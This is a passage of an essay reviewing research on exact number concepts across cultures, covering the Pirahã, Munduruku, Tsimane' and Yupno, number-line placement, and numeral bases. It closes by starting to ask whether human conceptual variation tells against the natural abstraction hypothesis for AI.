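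When the objects lay in an evenly spaced line, participants answered correctly about three quarters of the time even with the largest sets. In some harder versions, such as a line pointing away from the participant, scores for the largest sets fell to zero. In another task, participants watched nuts go into a can and come out one at a time, and said after each whether any were left. They made errors even with very small numbers.

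The average answer for each set size was almost exactly right, but the spread grew in proportion to the size. For sets above three, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) stayed at about 0.15, which is close to the figure for college students who estimate without counting. If the answers follow a bell curve with that spread, an estimator will be exactly right about 60% of the time for sets of four, 32% for eight and 26% for ten. A person can therefore be close on every trial and still fail most tests of exact matching.

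Gordon called this a rare case for "strong linguistic determinism", the view that a language can prevent its speakers from having certain concepts. But one result fits that view badly. When the batteries lay in uneven groups, accuracy fell as sets grew to six, then rose to almost perfect for sets of seven to ten. Gordon thinks participants probably matched each cluster of two or three separately. People can lay out exactly nine batteries this way without a word for nine, but they would have little reason to use the method if they had no notion of an exact match.

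Frank, Everett and colleagues tested the Pirahã vocabulary more systematically in *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008). They added spools of thread to a pile one at a time, up to ten, and asked how many there were. All six participants called a single spool *hói*. When the researchers instead started at ten and took spools away, with four other participants, *hói* was used for as many as six. Because its range changed in this way, *hói* probably means something like "few" or "fewer", so Pirahã seems to have no word even for "one".

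Before this naming test, the researchers had given fourteen adults in one village tasks that involved matching spools with rubber balloons, after practice with two and three objects. The researchers left the spools in view in the first three tasks below, put them behind a folder in the hidden task, and dropped them one by one into an opaque cup in the last. In a study published in 2012, Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated three of the tasks with fourteen people from a different village. Everett (2013) compares the results in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*.

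| Task | Frank and colleagues, correct trials | Everett and Madora, correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel line, one-to-one | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| Uneven groups | 50 of 56 | not repeated |
| Line pointing away | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden line | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Objects in a cup | 12 of 36 | not repeated |

The two studies agree on the tasks that require people to keep track of a quantity across a gap in space or time. Participants answered correctly 24 times out of 56 (43%), close to the 39% that an estimator with a spread of 0.15 would average over sets of four to ten. The studies disagree only about the parallel-line task, where a participant can succeed by putting one balloon beside each spool.

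Frank and colleagues suspected that Gordon's batteries had rolled about on an uneven surface. But Everett and Madora used spools and balloons on a table and still found many errors. Madora had lived in the village where Frank and colleagues worked and had taught people there to count, using newly invented number words and practice in recognising quantities. Everett considers this teaching, which Frank and colleagues didn't know about, the most plausible explanation for why their results differed, though not a certain one.

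This explanation fits the hidden task poorly. Number words should help most there, since a person could remember "seven" while the spools were out of sight, yet the two villages had identical scores. No one used the new words when asked how many spools there were, either. Practice in laying out matching rows explains the results better, since it would improve pairing without improving memory for totals. If so, people with no usable number words can learn to match large sets exactly, which counts against the strongest form of Gordon's claim.

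Everett also asked ten Pirahã speakers to copy a series of stomps made with a foot and a log. They answered one stomp with one, but they answered two stomps with an average of 3.75 and five with an average of 6.5. This is weak evidence about number concepts. Even infants can tell two from four, so such a large error for two stomps suggests that the participants didn't think they were supposed to match the number. Everett acknowledges that the request may have been too unfamiliar.

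### Munduruku arithmetic

The Munduruku, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, have a population of about 7,000 and words for one to five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) showed 55 of them up to fifteen dots at a time and asked how many there were. The speakers used the words for three, four and five loosely. They called five dots "five" on only 28% of trials, and used that word for as many as nine dots. English speakers do something similar when they say "ten people" for a group of eight or twelve.

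The Munduruku did well on tasks that required only approximate number. When shown two sets of 20 to 80 dots, even the youngest group, children of about five, picked the larger set 70.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The Weber fraction was 0.17 for the Munduruku and 0.12 for ten French speakers, who were slightly more precise. In a second task, participants watched two batches of dots drop into a can and compared the total with a third set. Every Munduruku group was right at least 80.7% of the time, and the Munduruku were as precise as the French speakers.

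In an exact subtraction task, participants saw some dots go into a can and some come out, then chose whether none, one or two remained. The Munduruku were nearly always right when the can began with fewer than four dots. When it began with eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. French participants made few errors at any starting number. The Munduruku have words for one and two and could also answer by pointing, so their errors didn't come from being unable to express the result.

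This failure is expected if people rely on an approximate sense of number. If the standard deviation of a person's impression of a number is 17% of that number, it is about 1.4 for eight and 1.2 for seven. The difference between the two impressions then has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the person can't reliably tell whether none, one or two dots are left.

The Munduruku have words for four and five but don't use them for exact quantities. Pica and colleagues therefore suggest that number names may not be enough, and that people need a counting routine that pairs each object with the next word in a fixed list. Some Munduruku could match dots to their fingers and toes when asked, but they did so slowly and rarely.

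Comparing the Munduruku with French speakers can't isolate the effect of counting, because the two groups also differ in schooling, language and much else. Among the Munduruku, bilingual and educated participants did slightly better at exact subtraction but no better on the approximate tasks.

### Homesigners in a numerate society

Some deaf people in Nicaragua grow up in hearing families that don't sign, far from any deaf community. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* describes how these people, called homesigners, invent their own gestures and use them as their main means of communication into adulthood. They have ordinary social lives among people who count.

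Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four adult homesigners in 2011, all of whom had jobs and handled money. The homesigners held up fingers to communicate about quantities, so they evidently thought number was worth communicating. They usually held up the right number of fingers for quantities up to three. Above three, the number was often close but wrong, and they made similar errors when they tried to match one set of objects to another.

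Living in a society that uses exact numbers is therefore not enough to give someone a reliable grasp of them. Having ten fingers is not enough either, unless the person has learned to use them as a fixed list. But the homesigners lacked an entire conventional language, not just number words, and that could have affected their memory or their understanding of the tasks. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing children, strengthens this concern by linking late exposure to language with difficulty tracking even small sets, though it leaves open whether broader mental skills are partly responsible.

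### Different counting ranges within one people

The Pirahã differ from Americans in more than vocabulary. They don't track age in years or use money or units of measurement, so they may be inexact because exact numbers rarely matter to them. The Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon allow a better comparison, because adults in the same population differ widely in how far they can count. Their language has base-ten number words that go above forty, but not everyone has learned them that far.

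For *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (2022), Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi tested thirty Tsimane' adults. Half could count only to somewhere between 6 and 20, and the other half could count past 40. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words*, each participant made a second line of pebbles to match a given line, either parallel to it or pointing away from it. The researchers added pebbles to the given line after a correct answer and removed them after an error, until the participant failed three times in a row at the same size or completed 20 trials.

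With parallel lines, the high counters made no errors, while the low counters were right 70% of the time on sets above five. With the line pointing away, the low counters lost track between 7 and 11 pebbles and the high counters after about 28. Pitt and colleagues then estimated the set size at which each person switched from exact answers to the scattered ones typical of estimation, and found that it was at or below the highest number the person could count to.

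This result is hard to explain by culture alone. If the Tsimane' cared little about exactness, someone who counts to 8 and a neighbour who counts to 15 should become inexact at about the same point. A general talent for number wouldn't explain why people's exact matching stopped within their own counting range, though it might explain why good counters were also good matchers. Schooling is a more serious alternative explanation, because the researchers did not decide how many number words each person learned. But in another Tsimane' study, *Procedures and principles of number*, how far people could count predicted how well they understood counting principles, while age and schooling did not reliably predict this.

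The evidence for an individual limit comes mainly from the low counters. If the researchers changed the set by one pebble at a time, a high counter who began at 10 and made no errors would have reached only 29 after 20 trials, well short of the end of their counting list. The low counters' score of 70% with parallel lines is also hard to compare with the Pirahã scores, because the task got harder as participants succeeded.

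The low counters could have used some other exact method when their number words ran out, but apparently didn't. The limit is therefore more than the almost trivial fact that nobody can count fourteen pebbles with a list that ends at ten. Edward Gibson, one of the researchers, said in an MIT news release republished by Medical Xpress (2022) that the representation needn't consist of words, and that fingers could also serve. On this view, representing exact numbers above about four requires some system of markers, most commonly spoken numerals.

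Children in northern Australia may have used another such system. Brian Butterworth and colleagues tested children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which lack words for high exact numbers, alongside English-speaking children in Melbourne. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that the groups did equally well on exact number tasks that did not require language. The northern children relied on the spatial arrangement of the objects, which the Melbourne children rarely did. Remembering where seven counters lie can help a child keep track of the quantity, as the word "seven" helps an English speaker.

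The Awetý, a community of about 365 people in Brazil, have number words but lack some of the cultural practices that usually go with them. They mostly barter, have little formal schooling in mathematics, and have no words for weeks, months or years. Earlier descriptions said their counting words stopped at five or ten, but *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports a shared counting system that goes up to exactly twenty. With numbers in that range, twelve Awetý speakers did about as well as twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on tasks that required no spoken answer. People evidently don't need clocks or a cash economy to match quantities exactly up to twenty.

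The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups, and the tests stopped at twenty. If enough Awetý speakers also know the higher Portuguese numerals, a study could compare them with those who don't on sets of 21 to 30. If exactness depends on how high people can count, only the speakers who know those numerals should remain exact.

### Creating a concept, remembering a quantity, or missing an innate ability

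The argument that number words create exact number concepts depends on four premises: that people without the words fail tasks that require exact numbers above three or four, that they understand what the experimenter wants, that nothing else about their lives explains the failure, and that they would succeed if they had the concepts.

The failures are well established where people must remember a total, but not where they can pair objects in full view. It is harder to tell whether participants understood the tasks. Their average answers followed the size of the set closely, so they were clearly trying to match quantity, but some may have thought a close match was enough. In *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number*, Frank (2012) points out that Gordon's results could reflect either this misunderstanding or the lack of a concept of an exact match. The corrected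 practice trials in the 2008 study made the misunderstanding less likely.

Cultural explanations challenge the third premise. In Scientific American's *Don't Count on It*, the linguist Daniel Everett, who lived with the Pirahã for years, says they don't need numbers. For example, they speak up when a canoe is so full that it might sink, rather than saying that it has room for three more people. A community with no use for exact quantities might lack both the words and practice in the skills, without either lack causing the other. The Tsimane' results make this less convincing as a complete explanation, but culture may still determine whether a community adopts number words.

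The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis defend strong nativism, the view that people are born with concepts of at least some exact numbers. In *Linguistic Determinism and the Innate Basis of Number* (2007), they argue that Gordon's experiments support neither linguistic determinism nor the wider claim that all number concepts are products of culture. The fourth premise looks doubtful. Pairing batteries one by one requires no concept of any particular number, so anyone who failed at it must have had some other difficulty. Someone could also have the concept of exactly seven but lose track of seven nuts in a can.

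Frank and colleagues avoid these problems by making a weaker claim about number words, which they call a "cognitive technology" for storing exact quantities and comparing them across time and space. In their view, the Pirahã understand that a set with one extra balloon no longer matches, so language did not create the idea of exact quantity. But they say their experiments provide no evidence that the Pirahã mentally represent the total of a large set.

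The word "concept" can mean two things here: the general idea that adding one object to a set changes its quantity, or a representation of an exact number, such as seven, that a person can store and reuse. The one-to-one results suggest that people can have the general idea without number words. The Tsimane' results suggest that people who have neither words for larger numbers nor any substitute for them don't have reusable representations of those numbers. Pitt and colleagues conclude that language enables large exact number concepts, which is reasonable if "concept" means a reusable representation but goes beyond their evidence if it means the general idea. A limit on what people can keep track of explains their result about as well.

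Schneider and Barner's *Children use one-to-one correspondence to establish equality after learning to count* reports that children start using pairing to test equality only once they can count, which complicates even the claim about the general idea. Perhaps counting teaches them what pairing is good for. This is compatible with the finding about Pirahã adults, who have had much longer to discover it without counting.

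Susan Carey and other psychologists who hold the bootstrapping account think children gain a new concept by learning to count. On this account, children first attach "one", "two" and "three" to small sets they can already keep track of. They then notice that each next word in the list goes with one more object, and extend this to words for sets too large to take in at a glance. A rival hypothesis, which Carey (2022) describes as "bold", is that mathematical knowledge arises from the approximate number system, the mechanism behind people's graded sense of quantity. Number words would then first get their meaning from rough impressions of a set's size.

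Laurence and Margolis think accounts of this kind leave out the crucial step, which is how a mind with only rough quantities and a way of tracking a few objects could learn something more precise than either. They propose an innate number module that responds to sets of exactly one, two, three and perhaps four, whatever the objects look like. Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel had earlier proposed something stronger, a complete innate counting system whose symbols children match to the words of their language. Karen Wynn's observations count against this stronger proposal. A three-year-old may recite numbers up to six but grab a random handful when asked for three objects, which would be surprising if the child already had such a system and only needed to learn the words for it.

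The evidence from people without number words counts against a complete innate number system more than against a small module. Both the Pirahã and the homesigners do best with sets of up to about three. The module hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that people can attend to three or four separate objects at once without having any concept of three. On either account, people have to learn an exact concept of twelve.

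In *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017), the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argues that evolution did not give people a capacity specifically for number. He calls the abilities to judge quantity that humans share with other animals "quantical", to distinguish them from numerical cognition, which is exact and uses symbols. He compares numerical cognition to snowboarding, which depends on evolved abilities such as balance and limb coordination but is not itself an evolved capacity. Núñez thinks researchers who treat a fish's preference for the larger shoal as early arithmetic make the same mistake as someone who calls crawling an early form of snowboarding.

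Núñez is right that an ability can be necessary for arithmetic without having evolved for it. But part of his conclusion follows from his definition of number. If number is defined partly by being referred to with symbols, then animals and infants without symbols can't fully have it, whatever experiments find. Whether the evolved abilities develop into exact number without cultural help is a factual question, and studies of adults who don't count suggest that these abilities usually don't for quantities above about four.

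O'Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *The Cultural Origins of Symbolic Number*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They derive six predictions from strong nativism and argue that anthropology and research on child development contradict all of them. For instance, if biology fixed exact number concepts, it would be surprising that some societies have no number system and that the systems of others vary so much. They attribute these differences to economic and social needs. A nativist can reply that people could have innate concepts of one, two and three without inventing numerals. That reply defends Laurence and Margolis's small module, but it does little to support the claim that people are born with the entire series of number concepts.

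### What people share without counting

Researchers found an approximate sense of number in every group in this section that they tested for it, and its precision is similar across groups. Estimates by the Pirahã and by American students both vary by about 15%, and the Munduruku are only slightly less precise than the French when comparing large sets. By the standards of matching set out earlier, this is good evidence of a match in use. It also suggests a match in mechanism, since infants and many animals show the same pattern of errors.

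All the groups can also deal exactly with sets of up to about three, at least in simple tasks. Researchers dispute whether this amounts to having concepts of one, two and three. Most groups can also match larger sets exactly when the objects stay in view, but the results from the two Pirahã villages differ too much to call this ability universal.

People differ in whether they can keep an exact larger number in mind, compare it with another later, and calculate with it. Learning to do this also changes what they can notice about numbers. Language Log's *The cognitive technology of number* (2008) describes a five-year-old who said that some numbers are "fair", because two friends can share them equally, and others are "unfair", because they can't. A person who can only estimate whether a pile holds eleven or twelve nuts could still deal them out in pairs and see whether one was left over,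 but wouldn't have an exact number to call fair or unfair.

Nothing in these studies suggests that the people who failed the tasks were incapable of learning. Everett expects that the Pirahã would excel at the same tasks if they learned number words as children. Gordon considered Pirahã incommensurable with languages that have exact numerals, but Madora coined new number words in it, so speakers could in principle add the words needed for translation. They would also have to learn the counting routine that gives those words an exact meaning.

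## How mental number lines and numeral systems vary

Two people can both know that twelve is more than seven and still think about numbers differently. They may differ in whether they picture numbers as evenly spaced points running from left to right, and in whether they think of twelve as ten and two or as a place on the body. Much of the evidence about these differences comes from how people compare numbers and where they put them on a line.

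### Comparing numbers

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how educated adults decide which of two digits is larger. An adult might have memorised the answer for every pair, might count the steps between the digits, or might compare them as people compare the lengths of two bars. Dehaene (1990) describes their finding that people answer faster when the digits are further apart. This distance effect also occurs when people compare bars. Counting steps should produce the opposite pattern, and memorisation would not obviously produce any pattern.

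The distance effect, like the size and ratio effects, follows if a person's impression of a number varies from one occasion to the next, and varies more for larger numbers. Under Weber's law, the standard deviation of the impression of n is w × n, where w is the Weber fraction. The chance of correctly picking the larger of a and b is then

P(correct) = Φ( |a − b| / (w √(a² + b²)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two numbers are equal and approaches 100% as they move apart. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018), in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, found an average Weber fraction of 0.22 across 47 samples of young adults. With that value, the formula gives these results for sets of dots shown too briefly to count.

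| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Chance of picking the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 2 | 1.20 | 72% |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 2.00 | 98% |
| 110 and 120 | 10 | 1.09 | 61% |
| 100 and 120 | 20 | 1.20 | 72% |

If w is 0.22, the threshold for 100 dots is 122, and the formula predicts about 74% accuracy in comparing those two numbers of dots. Educated adults make few errors with digits, so the same effects appear mainly in how quickly they answer.

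The threshold depends heavily on the test. The average Weber fractions of the 47 samples ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, which would put the threshold for 100 dots between 109 and 161. One reason is that a set with more dots usually covers more area or has smaller dots, so people can use these cues instead of number. Tests that controlled for several of these cues at once gave an average of 0.29, compared with 0.18 for the popular Panamath test. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld therefore advise against comparing Weber fractions from different tests. The earlier comparison between Munduruku and French speakers avoids this problem because both groups took the same test.

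Weber's law doesn't require people to represent numbers on a logarithmic line, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. The formula above assumes evenly spaced numbers with impressions that become less precise as the numbers grow. If the numbers instead lie at their logarithms and every impression has the same standard deviation, 0.22, the chance of telling 10 from 12 is Φ(ln 1.2 / (0.22 √2)), which is again 72%. Comparison tasks of this kind can therefore hardly distinguish the two arrangements.

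### Placing numbers on a line

Researchers also study spacing by asking people to place numbers on a line. Western kindergarteners often put 10 near the middle of a line from 0 to 100. Between first and fourth grade, children begin to space the numbers evenly. This change could come from schooling or from growing up.

To separate these explanations, *Log or Linear?* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2008) tested 33 Munduruku adults and children, most of whom had little or no schooling. A screen showed a line with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. Participants then saw or heard other numbers in random order, as sets of dots, series of tones, Munduruku words or Portuguese words, and pointed to where each belonged on the line. A separate part of the experiment used sets of 10 to 100 dots. The only practice was with the two end points, so nobody showed the participants where to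 put the numbers in between.

On average, the Munduruku placed larger numbers further to the right in every format, but they gave more space to small numbers. They put 3 or 4 at the middle of the line, close to the logarithmic midpoint of 3.2 (the square root of ten) and well below the evenly spaced midpoint of 5.5. Dehaene and colleagues fitted the placements with a combination of an evenly spaced scale and a logarithmic one. Adding the logarithmic scale improved the fit in every format, though only marginally for Portuguese words.

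American adults evenly spaced number words, in both English and Spanish, and sets of one to ten dots, which they could easily count. Their placements of tones and of sets of 10 to 100 dots were also compressed. The Munduruku were significantly more compressed than the Americans only for one to ten dots and for number words in their first language.

Schooling made no detectable difference to the Munduruku's placements overall, but it did for Portuguese words. Participants with a year or two of schooling placed these words logarithmically, while those with more schooling spaced them evenly. Yet the more educated group still placed dots and Munduruku words logarithmically. One person can therefore use both kinds of spacing, depending on the format. (Those with no schooling placed the Portuguese words so erratically that many probably didn't know what they meant.)

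Dehaene and colleagues concluded that all people intuitively map numbers onto space, that this mapping is logarithmic at first, and that even spacing is a cultural invention. Knowing how to count is not enough to learn even spacing, since young children and bilingual Munduruku can count but still place larger numbers closer together. They speculated that people learn even spacing by measuring things with a fixed unit, or by adding and subtracting until they see every number as one more than the last.

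### Where the compression comes from

Jessica Cantlon and colleagues objected that the Munduruku might represent numbers as evenly spaced, with less precision for larger ones, but place them according to how similar they seem. In *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* (2009), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues replied that this would not explain why the same people responded differently to Portuguese words. They added that if the scale is logarithmic, a person's estimates of a given number should have a longer tail on the high side, whereas the rival theory predicts a symmetrical spread. They said the studies of estimates and of nerve cells available at the time supported the logarithmic theory.

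A more serious challenge came from studies of how people handle uncertainty. Someone who is unsure where a number belongs may unconsciously shift the answer towards recent numbers or the middle of the range. Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2014), in *Compressive mapping of number to space reflects dynamic encoding mechanisms*, modelled this shift as

Rᵢ = (1 − W)Nᵢ + W Rᵢ₋₁

where Nᵢ is the current number, Rᵢ₋₁ is the previous response and W is the weight a person gives to it. If W is 0.12 and the last response was 20, a set of 80 dots goes at 72.8. In their model, W rises when the person is less certain. People recognise very small sets exactly, so these stay in place while larger numbers move towards the middle, and the result looks much like a logarithmic scale. Five adults placed dots on a line from 1 to 100 in this experiment, and their responses did depend on the previous number. When they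 also had to do a difficult visual task, both this dependence and the compression increased.

If earlier numbers cause the compression, there should be none on the first trial. Kim and Opfer tested this in *Development of Numerosity Estimation*, using an index that is 0 for even spacing and 1 for fully logarithmic spacing. The index for 80 students was 0.70 on the first trial and 0.18 on the twentieth. For 70 children aged five and six, it was 1.00 on both. Earlier numbers therefore can't fully explain the compression.

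But people also come to a first trial with expectations. *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding* confirmed the first-trial compression in 78 adults and found that a model in which people place their answers closer to the middle when uncertain explained it as well as a logarithmic scale did. In a second experiment, 90 people placed blurred patches of colour on a line between two colours. Their placements were logarithmic when the patches were noisier at the high end, and curved the other way when the patches were noisier at the low end. People probably don't have an inner colour scale that reverses with the noise, so uncertainty alone can apparently produce curved placements.

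Uncertainty might also account for the difference between Portuguese and Munduruku words. One Munduruku expression in the experiment means roughly "one handful and four on the side", and speakers very rarely use such phrases. A schooled participant could well be surer of the Portuguese word for nine. Similarly, Americans could count ten dots but not eighty, and they compressed only the larger sets. This explanation needs a direct test among the Munduruku, such as measuring how sure each person is of each word.

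Placements may also not directly reveal an inner scale. *Money counts* describes the argument that people solve the task by proportional reasoning, such as judging whether a number is about half of the largest one. Studies of preschool children disagree about whether compression comes first in childhood. *More linear than log?* found that when children aged three to five placed sets of dots, their spacing was closer to linear than logarithmic.

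Even the loss of precision with larger numbers depends on the situation. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense* (2026), Prat-Carrabin and Woodford asked 36 people to estimate the number of dots in sets. The standard deviation of the estimates for 60 dots was 4.2 when the sets ranged from 50 to 70 dots, and 8.4 when they ranged from 30 to 90. Within each range, the estimates did not become steadily more variable as the number grew. The researchers think the brain devotes more of its limited resources to precision when a task rewards it. If so, a person's number geometry is partly a response to the current task, and a single measurement may not reveal a permanent arrangement.

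### People who don't use a number line

The critics above disagree about why placements are compressed, but they assume that people will spread numbers along a line. Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, tested this assumption with the Yupno, who live by farming in the mountains of Papua New Guinea. Their language has number words beyond twenty, but they have no tools or practices for precise measurement. Before the main task, participants heard number words from one to ten and picked out that many fruits. The fourteen unschooled adults who passed this test got 96.4% of the answers right, so they had exact number concepts.

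The researchers then showed them a 22-centimetre line, described it as a path, and said that 1 belonged at the left end and 10 at the right. Ten of the fourteen repeatedly failed to match these two numbers to their ends in at least one format. When participants given the simpler instructions succeeded, they also put the numbers in between at the ends. The table gives their median placements on a scale from 1 to 10, next to the positions that even and logarithmic spacing would predict.

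| Number | Even spacing | Logarithmic spacing | Unschooled Yupno |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 9.82 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 10.01 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 9.99 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 10.01 |

Fuller instructions, which showed that 5 went between the ends, didn't help six other participants. The only one who matched the ends correctly in every format used three places, for small, medium and large numbers. Yupno adults with at least eight years of schooling used the whole line, though they favoured the ends more than Californians did.

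Núñez and colleagues noticed that Munduruku participants had also mostly used the ends of the line in 13 of 35 runs, although the report's averages suggested a smooth curve. This weakens the claim that everyone intuitively maps numbers onto a line. More Munduruku than Yupno spread their answers out, possibly because the Munduruku's screen always showed one dot at one end and ten at the other, while the Yupno saw a bare line.

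The Yupno results are less informative about how people store numbers. Someone who doesn't put 10 at its end of the line after a demonstration may not have understood the task, in which case their other placements are weak evidence of how they space numbers mentally. But that misunderstanding would suggest that placing numbers along a line is less natural than the 2008 study suggested, since adults who can count out nine fruits should not otherwise need school to understand the request.

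People without much schooling may still arrange numbers in order. Pitt, Ferrigno and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial concepts of number, size, and time in an indigenous culture*, asked 96 Tsimane' adults to line up blocks marked with one to five dots. Most put them in order, but they were as likely to go from right to left as from left to right. All 18 American adults went from left to right, while American children aged three to five had no preferred direction. In a second experiment, Tsimane' adults ordered cards by number, size and age, and often used opposite directions for different properties.

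Left-to-right order seems to come from practices such as reading and counting, but some link between number and space may begin much earlier, before children learn these. In a lecture, Dehaene (2025) cited experiments in which babies no more than three days old expected number and spatial extent to be related. In adults, the direction is flexible. Western adults usually associate small numbers with the left, but imagining a clock face, where the small numbers are on the right, can reverse this.

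### Body counts and bases

Numeral systems vary even more widely than number lines. Many Amazonian languages have numerals only up to about four, and most languages of the Pano family have established words only for one and two. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes how speakers have recently borrowed Spanish numerals and invented longer expressions without a numerical base.

The Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea traditionally count on 27 parts of the upper body, as the psychologist Geoffrey Saxe described in the 1980s. They start at one thumb, continue across the hand, up the arm and around the head, and finish at the little finger of the other hand. The ear on the first side is twelve and the nose is fourteen. The Yupno also count on the body, but they go from the thumb of the second hand, which is ten, to a toe for eleven. Such a system gives every number a definite place, but it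 doesn't give meaning to the distances between places.

A base lets people build large numbers from a few words or signs. In base ten, ten ones make a ten and ten tens make a hundred. Languages can also mix bases. In Frank's example, ninety-nine is 90 + 9 in English but 4 × 20 + 10 + 9 in French, which still uses twenty in part of its counting. He distinguishes these representations from the routines people use with them, such as the steps of written addition. Changing the representation can make a different routine easier.

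People on Mangareva, an island in French Polynesia, had an unusual system for counting certain goods. Andrea Bender and Sieghard Beller, who study numeral systems, describe it as a mixture of base ten and binary steps. The islanders counted from one to nine in the ordinary way and had separate words for 10, 20, 40 and 80. Seventy was 40 + 20 + 10, and thirty was 20 + 10. To add them, a person could combine the two tens into a 20, two of the resulting three twenties into a 40, and the two forties into an 80, leaving 80 + 20, or 100. The only rule needed is that two of one unit make one of the next, so nobody has to remember that seven tens and three tens make ten tens.

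Scribes in ancient Mesopotamia used base sixty. According to *Strange and Wonderful* (Overmann, 2024), their place-value system, in which a sign's position determines its value, appeared at the end of the third millennium BCE, more than a thousand years after writing began. Within each place they still grouped by ten, so they wrote 14 with one sign for ten and four signs for one.

We can see what difference the base makes by writing 204 in both systems:

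- Base ten: 204 = 2 × 100 + 0 × 10 + 4
- Base sixty: 3,24 = 3 × 60 + 24

The second line is familiar from clocks, since 204 minutes is 3 hours and 24 minutes. It also makes it easy to see that 204 is a multiple of twelve, because 60 and 24 both are. In base ten, the final 4 shows only that the number is even and not a multiple of five. But base ten makes it obvious that 204 is just over 200, a round number that becomes 3,20 in base sixty and no longer looks round. Base sixty also requires more multiplication facts, 1,770 for pairs of values from 1 to 59 compared with 45 for pairs of digits from 1 to 9. Mesopotamian scribes dealt with this by using written tables, which they copied out as part of their training.

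### How a base affects comparison

A base may also affect how adults think about a number's size. Psychologists long assumed that people turn a number such as 47 into a single impression of quantity before comparing it with another. If so, it shouldn't matter how the tens and units compare separately.

Nuerk (2001), in *Decade breaks in the mental number line?*, challenged this assumption with what is now called the unit–decade compatibility effect. In the pair 42 and 57, the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. In 47 and 62, the larger number has the smaller units digit. Both pairs differ by 15, but people are usually slower and make more mistakes when the digits conflict. The units are irrelevant whenever the tens differ, yet people don't seem able to ignore them completely. (The ratio in the second pair is also slightly smaller, so a fair test has to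 balance such differences across many pairs.)

Sumalvico and Nuerk, in *Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*, combined 63 studies of the effect. In the 56 experiments with usable figures, it accounted on average for 37% of the variation in responses (η² = 0.37), which is large, although its size varied strongly with the design and the participants. *Language influences on numerical development* lists versions of the effect in speakers of German, Dutch, English, Spanish, Italian and Hebrew. All of these people compared Arabic numerals, so the effect may come from reading place-value notation and not from a change in their sense of quantity, and there is no reason to expect it when people compare two piles of objects.

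Number words may also have an influence. Germans say "two-and-forty" for 42, and earlier studies found a larger effect in German speakers than in English speakers, even when the numbers were shown as digits. Hearing the units first may give them more weight. But the difference is subtle, and *On the limits of language influences on numerical cognition* found no such influence of word order when adults compared three-digit numbers.

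In *Number comparison in bilinguals is not affected by their second language*, Göbel, Shiron and colleagues (2026) expected regular use of English to reduce the effect in German speakers. They compared 31 people who mainly used German with 30 German-English bilinguals living in English-speaking countries and found no significant difference. In a second experiment, describing a scene in English or German just before comparing numbers didn't change the effect either. The groups in the first experiment were smaller than planned, so a slight influence remains possible. The habits people form when they first learn numbers may be hard to change.

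### What stays the same

The variation in spacing, direction, base and range doesn't extend to arithmetic. Seventeen nuts can't be arranged in two or more equal rows of more than one nut, whether the person arranging them counts in tens, in sixties or along the arm. An Oksapmin speaker who counts seven sweet potatoes and then five more ends at the ear, which stands for twelve, the same total an English speaker gets. If their totals differed, both would look for a counting mistake.

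Overmann notes that numbers work the same way for everyone, and that people who discover prime numbers in different places discover the same ones. Plato's explanation was that numbers exist independently of minds, while the psychologist Jean Piaget attributed the sameness to the way the mind develops. Overmann thinks numbers get their properties from the objects people use to represent them, such as fingers, tokens and written tables, and that societies differ because they use different objects or use them differently. This explains well why one society has multiplication tables and another stops counting at 27. It is less convincing as an explanation of arithmetic itself, since such different objects lead to the same sums.

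A simpler explanation is that anyone who pairs objects one by one with a fixed series of markers must get the same results, whatever the markers are. As in Benacerraf's argument, only the order of the markers matters, not their spacing or base. This explanation applies only where people use exact numbers, and only up to the limit of their numerals or other markers. The Pirahã, who have no exact number words, lack a customary way of stating the sum of seven and five, rather than having a different arithmetic in which it is eleven.

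## Whether differences among people predict differences from AI

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different minds will arrive at similar concepts. Yet even people who live in the same country can differ in whether they have a reusable concept of exactly twelve. This suggests an argument against the hypothesis:

1. If minds of many kinds converge on the same concepts, people should certainly converge with one another.
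2. People are far more alike than people and AI systems are.
3. People's concepts differ from culture to culture.

Strong convergence between people and AI is therefore unlikely, since concepts differ even among people. For example, Western thought drew a sharp line between humans and animals, which may have made evolution harder to accept in Europe than in East Asia. A modern sailor would also struggle to follow the concepts of traditional Polynesian navigation. The experiments on number allow a firmer test.

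The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that minds lie on a single scale of similarity. Without that assumption, the variation among people would not set a minimum for the difference between people and AI.

### A missing concept or a missing tool

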